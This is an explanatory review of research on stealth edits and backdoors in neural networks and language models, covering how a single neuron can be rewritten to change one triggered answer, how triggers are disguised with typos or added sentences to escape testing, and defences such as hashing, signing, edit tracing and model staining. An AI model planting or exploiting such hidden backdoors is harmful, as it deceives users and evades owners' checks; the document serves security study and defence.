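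*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be hidden so that no efficient test of the model's answers can find it and, for certain simple networks, neither can an inspection of the weights. A stealth attack lacks this protection against inspection. The neuron's weights are proportional to the trigger's feature vector, or to its displacement from the target's feature vector, so anyone who suspected the right neuron could read that vector's direction from the weights.

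### Narrower layers, pruning and hashes

Tyukin and colleagues propose making networks deeper and narrower, which lowers the dimension available to the attacker. But in their experiments, a more distant trigger restored the full success rate. Keeping a wide layer but leaving most of its features inactive may help even less. Under the further assumption on the data, an attacker who can move the trigger's vector in only five of 200 directions still has a guaranteed success rate of 67% at a miss of 0.01.

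Pruning, which removes redundant neurons, leaves an attacker fewer neurons to alter unnoticed. The attacker could still add a neuron, but a check of the network's structure would catch that, so the two measures work better together. A pruned network may still contain a neuron whose loss changes too few answers for the owner to notice.

A third proposal is to make accurate triggers hard to find. This looks like the weakest defence, because triggers that missed by 40% worked in the experiments. The researchers also acknowledge that hiding the information an attacker uses to search for triggers does not always prevent the search.

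A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice changing even one weight always changes it. An owner who recorded the hash of a sound model can detect any later stealth attack on the file, no matter how silent the neuron or how high the dimension. Tyukin and colleagues suggest repeating the check while the model is in use.

But if a developer alters the model before anyone records the hash, the hash will match the altered model and every later check will pass. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, likewise points out that a software package's stored hash can show that the file has not changed, but not that it was right to begin with. Hashing therefore protects well against tampering after a trusted release but poorly against the corrupt team member in the original scenario.

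### How far had model signing spread by 2026?

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity, so users can check who released a file and whether it has changed since. The industry group CoSAI, in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. A signature made straight after training makes such tampering detectable, but it does not help if the attacker acts during training or controls the signing key. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes a similar weakness in software registries, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

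Adoption of model signing had begun but was uneven. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this at scale. The signatures follow a common standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Google's hub Kaggle prototyped automatic signing, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

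Records of where models come from were even less complete. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, only 29.6% had a base model listed in their metadata and 7.1% had their training data listed, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Without these records, outsiders can hardly check how a model's weights were produced.

Even a signed release may not protect its users, because many run compressed copies made by third parties, and the original signature does not cover those copies. A dishonest converter can alter a copy and put a valid signature on it. The best check is to repeat the compression and compare the files bit for bit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found none that recorded all the information this requires.

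Compressed model files are hard to check by reproducing them, mostly because of poor record-keeping. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the standard compressed files from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly. Such a match would rule out a neuron altered during compression, but not one already altered in the original, because that alteration would carry over into both copies.

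## Can one answer of a language model be rewritten and nothing else?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, answering a prompt with a fluent falsehood. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a way to correct a single hallucination without retraining the model. A stealth edit directly changes a few of the model's weights and is intended to alter its response to one prompt, called the trigger, and no other. The edit is a corrector built into the model. If an attacker secretly makes the same change, it is called a stealth attack.

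### A detector and a replacement output

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a feature vector for each token through a stack of blocks. Each neuron in a block has a row of weights that determines which feature vectors activate it, and a column of weights that it adds to the feature vector when it is active.

A stealth edit replaces one neuron. The neuron's new row of weights is a detector, a linear separator built from the feature vector at the trigger's last token. That feature vector reflects the whole prompt. The new column of weights is an output vector that leads the model to the corrected response. The editor finds this output vector by gradient descent, making small adjustments that each reduce the error.

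Language models rescale feature vectors before each block, and after a simple change of coordinates, these vectors all lie on a sphere of radius 1. A flat cut just below the trigger's vector separates a small cap around it from the rest of the sphere. The researchers set the depth of this cap, θ, to 0.005, so the detector responds only to vectors within about 5.7 degrees of the trigger's vector.

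To make many corrections, an owner can add a new block, which Sutton and colleagues call a jet-pack. It holds one detector and one output vector per correction, so the owner can add or delete corrections individually. The jet-pack first subtracts from each feature vector the average for ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, and rescales the result to length 1. This spreads the vectors farther apart on the sphere and makes them easier to separate.

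Earlier editing methods work differently:

- ROME, a common method for changing single facts, adds a term to a weight matrix. The term acts on every input, so each edit slightly shifts the features of every prompt. A stealth edit's detector is almost silent unless the trigger appears.
- Transformer-Patcher also gives each mistake its own neuron, but it trains that neuron and usually puts it in the last layer. Stealth edits work best about halfway through the model.
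- GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), keeps a dictionary of feature vectors and substitutes a stored output when a new vector is close enough to an entry. On a sphere, being close to a point is the same as lying beyond a flat cut, so the theory of stealth edits covers GRACE too.

### How often another prompt sets off the edit

The answer depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's feature vectors, which measures how easily pairs of them can be separated. Let x and y be the vectors of two random prompts, and let P be the probability that the inner product (x − y, y) is at least some threshold δ. The intrinsic dimension at that threshold is

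d = −1 − log₂ P.

For uniform points in an n-dimensional ball and δ = 0, P is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so d = n. For vectors on the sphere, P is how often two prompts lie within a certain angle of each other.

The main theorem follows in a few steps. Any two vectors in the detector's cap are at most 11.5 degrees apart, which corresponds to δ = 2θ(θ − 2), or about −0.02. Let q be the probability that a random prompt falls in the cap. Two independent prompts both fall there with probability q², which cannot exceed the probability that two prompts are that close, 2^(−(1+d)). Taking square roots gives

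q ≤ 2^(−(1+d)/2).

If d = 20, an unrelated prompt sets off the edit with probability at most 2^(−10.5), or about 1 in 1,450. A service answering a million unrelated prompts a day could therefore give the edited response about 690 times a day without violating the bound. If the trigger is itself a random prompt from the same source, the average rate is at most 2^(−21), or about one in two million. The first bound is the square root of the second because it holds for any trigger, even one in a dense cluster.

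Measured intrinsic dimensions are far lower than the thousands of coordinates in a feature vector. In layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues estimated 16.7 for the jet-pack and 13.9 for GRACE, which lacks the subtraction step. For each detector, these give bounds of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 175. With 10,000 detectors in one block, the bounds add up to more than 1, so they guarantee nothing about the total risk. Keeping that risk below 1% would take an intrinsic dimension of about 39.

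### Tests on three models

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, which use the standard transformer design, and Mamba 1.4B, which uses a different one. They took prompts from two collections, MCF (factual statements to complete) and ZsRE (factual questions). They counted any answer that differed from the collection's as a hallucination, even if it was true. The tests therefore measure how well the method imposes a chosen answer, not how many real errors it repairs.

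For each collection, the researchers made 1,000 edits, one at a time, at various depths. Edits in early layers succeeded less often, and the low intrinsic dimension there made the guarantees weak. In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the collection activated a detector. They also ran detectors for 1,000 edits on thousands of passages from the Pile, a broad text dataset. The false activation rate was zero in Llama and GPT-J and about 0.016% in Mamba.

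They measured side effects by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They divided the edited model's perplexity on the original model's responses by the original model's own, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Single stealth edits gave average ratios of 1.0007 in Llama and 1.0008 in GPT-J, compared with 1.036 and 1.068 for ROME.

In later layers, most of this small effect came from removing the old neuron. Setting that neuron to zero, without adding an edit, raised perplexity nearly as much as the edit did. The exam benchmark MMLU-Pro could hardly have revealed any damage, because even the unedited GPT-J scored about 12.6%, barely better than guessing among ten options. The model scored 12.6% both with an edit and with the neuron only zeroed.

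Jet-packs with 1,000 or 4,000 corrections also had very few false activations and side effects, except in Mamba's early layers, where many detectors responded to one another's triggers. In a larger test with 10,000 corrections, 99.8% worked in Llama and all worked in the other two models. Between 0.02% and 0.08% of 10,877 other MCF prompts set off a detector, and no Wikipedia prompt did. These success rates measure only interference between corrections, because the researchers left out any correction that had failed on its own. The false activation rates are much lower than the theorem can guarantee for a block of this size.

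### Why an editable model is also open to tampering

An attacker and someone repairing a model both need a detector that responds to one prompt and no other. A high intrinsic dimension guarantees such a detector. Training the model to have a lower intrinsic dimension would weaken this guarantee for an attacker, but it would also make repairs less selective.

The attacks in the paper disguise the trigger by adding random typing errors to a prompt or placing an unrelated sentence before it. For these attacks, a second theorem shows that any fixed test prompt sets off the attack with probability at most 2^(−(1+d)/2), where d is now the intrinsic dimension of the set from which the attacker draws the trigger. At d = 20, an owner who runs 100 tests has at most a 7% chance of setting off the attack. At about 1,450 tests, the theorem no longer limits the owner's chance of success, but the owner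 still isn't guaranteed to find the attack.

For each collection, the researchers tested 500 prompts with typing errors and 300 with each of two kinds of added sentence. The attacks had little effect on the model's responses to other prompts, and differently corrupted versions of the same prompt rarely activated the attacks. Before measuring this, the researchers discarded triggers whose clean version activated the detector.

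Sutton and colleagues conclude that using a language model requires trusting every person and computer that has had access to its weights. They consider it a security risk to widely share models that no one can audit, especially when a model can run code or write to a database. Anyone who can change the weights could already do cruder damage, but stealth edits take little computation, need no training data and can go undetected in ordinary tests of the model's answers.

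### Rewording the prompt usually escapes the edit

A detector this narrow may miss a paraphrase of its trigger. Sutton and colleagues did not measure this, since they wanted to change the response to a single prompt. The closest evidence comes from *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024), which used GRACE to make 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7b. The edited model kept its original answers to 99.7% of unrelated prompts, but gave the new answer to only 0.2% of paraphrases.

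A wider cap would catch more paraphrases, but also more unrelated prompts, because feature vectors reflect wording as well as meaning. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can lie closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Rizwan and colleagues found that an unrelated prompt was closer than a paraphrase in 11% of test cases for Llama-2-7b and 46% for the smaller model T5-small. In stealth edits, raising θ from 0.005 to 0.05 increases the worst-case rate of false activation to roughly 10% or more in most layers.

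The trade-off may be milder than Sutton and colleagues suggest. With GRACE, the model's retention score was 0.69 after 1,000 edits, which they cite as clear evidence of lost selectivity, but *Aging with GRACE* reports that the model scored 0.72 on the same test before any edits. Rizwan, Rosati and co-authors also trained a small network to bring paraphrases together and push similarly worded prompts apart. On Llama-2-7b, the network extended edits to 90.6% of paraphrases but preserved only 86.9% of the answers to unrelated prompts.

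Newer models still have this problem. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same influence of wording at every depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Editing the models' weights also changed their responses to similarly worded prompts.

An editor can rewrite the answer to one exact prompt with almost no effect on the answers to other prompts, but it is much harder to change what the model says about a fact however the question is worded. This seriously limits repair, since users rarely repeat a question word for word. It limits attacks less, because an attacker chooses the wording and may be able to supply the prompt, although ordinary users are unlikely to set off the attack by chance.

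Measures of selectivity can be misleading. Many studies check whether an edited model still gives a reference answer to unrelated questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that Llama 3's answers matched only about 33% of ZsRE's reference answers even before editing. They recommend comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit instead. The perplexity ratio does this, but a rare large change may not be visible in an average, so the counts of false activations are stronger evidence.

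All three models in the stealth-edit tests are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The theorem applies to any model with this block structure, but its guarantee depends on an intrinsic dimension that someone has to measure. The published figures do not show how selective edits would be in the largest current models.

### Can anyone find an edit in the weights?

An owner with a trusted copy of the model can detect an edit by comparing hashes. Without one, a defender has to look for traces in the weights, which works well for some kinds of edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify, from the edited weights alone, the answer that a ROME edit had inserted. Its accuracy was 99% for GPT2-XL, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5.

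They could also undo many edits without knowing what had changed. A ROME edit tends to dominate the strongest components of the weight matrix, so removing the strongest few often restores the original answer. At the best settings, this worked for about 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that a single mask, which selects the same weights for every edited fact, reversed over 70% of unseen edits by ROME and its successor MEMIT.

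These results weaken the claim that no one can audit shared models, but they concern ROME and related methods, which leave different traces from a stealth edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a simple classifier that recognises ROME and MEMIT edits from a model's outputs and internal features. Youssef and colleagues point out that such classifiers need a list of facts that someone may have edited, whereas a defender looking for a stealth attack does not know the trigger.

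Inspecting the weights may still reveal a stealth edit. The published experiments multiply the detector's response by 10,000, so its row should contain unusually large weights. Sutton and colleagues did not test whether these weights would reveal the edit. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, calls for methods that detect any kind of edit from the weights alone, and for models that only the holder of a private key can edit.

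### Stains and locks

Owners can also use a selective detector to protect their models. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this by planting detectors in image models. A stain is a hidden response to a secret image, which helps an owner recognise a stolen copy. A lock adds a disruptor that spoils the model's output and a detector that cancels the disruption when it finds a small secret patch in the corner of the image. Neither method needs retraining or access to the training data.

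The detector's weights form a random vector of length 1, and two guarantees limit how often ordinary images activate it. The first is an average over random detectors. If the feature vectors have n coordinates, total variance V and a mean of length m, the chance that a response exceeds a threshold Δ (larger than m) is at most about V/(n(Δ − m)²). This bound falls in proportion to 1/n, much more slowly than the exponential bounds for stealth edits.

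The second guarantee applies to a detector already in place and uses only a count of its false activations on sample data. If 2,000 independent samples produce no false activations, the guarantee limits the false activation rate to about 4.3%, and more samples lower this limit.

The results were much better than these bounds. The researchers stained four standard image models, using 40 or 50 random detectors per layer, and no ordinary image activated a detector more strongly than that detector's secret image did. In Swin-b, a newer type of image model, stains lowered accuracy by 0.55% on average. With the patch, locked models performed almost as well as they originally had, although the object detector Faster-RCNN recovered less fully in some cases. Placement matters because early layers may have too few dimensions for a reliable detector, while later layers need a larger patch, which can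 cover useful parts of the image.

A thief might remove a silent detector by pruning, so the researchers suggest adding its weights to those of a working neuron. Anyone with a leaked patch can get past the lock, but the owner can replace the lock without retraining. A more basic problem for stains is that anyone with access to the weights can add their own stain and claim the model. Sutton and colleagues say this is possible with every known staining method. A stain can help an owner trace a copy, but proving ownership also requires evidence of whose stain came first.
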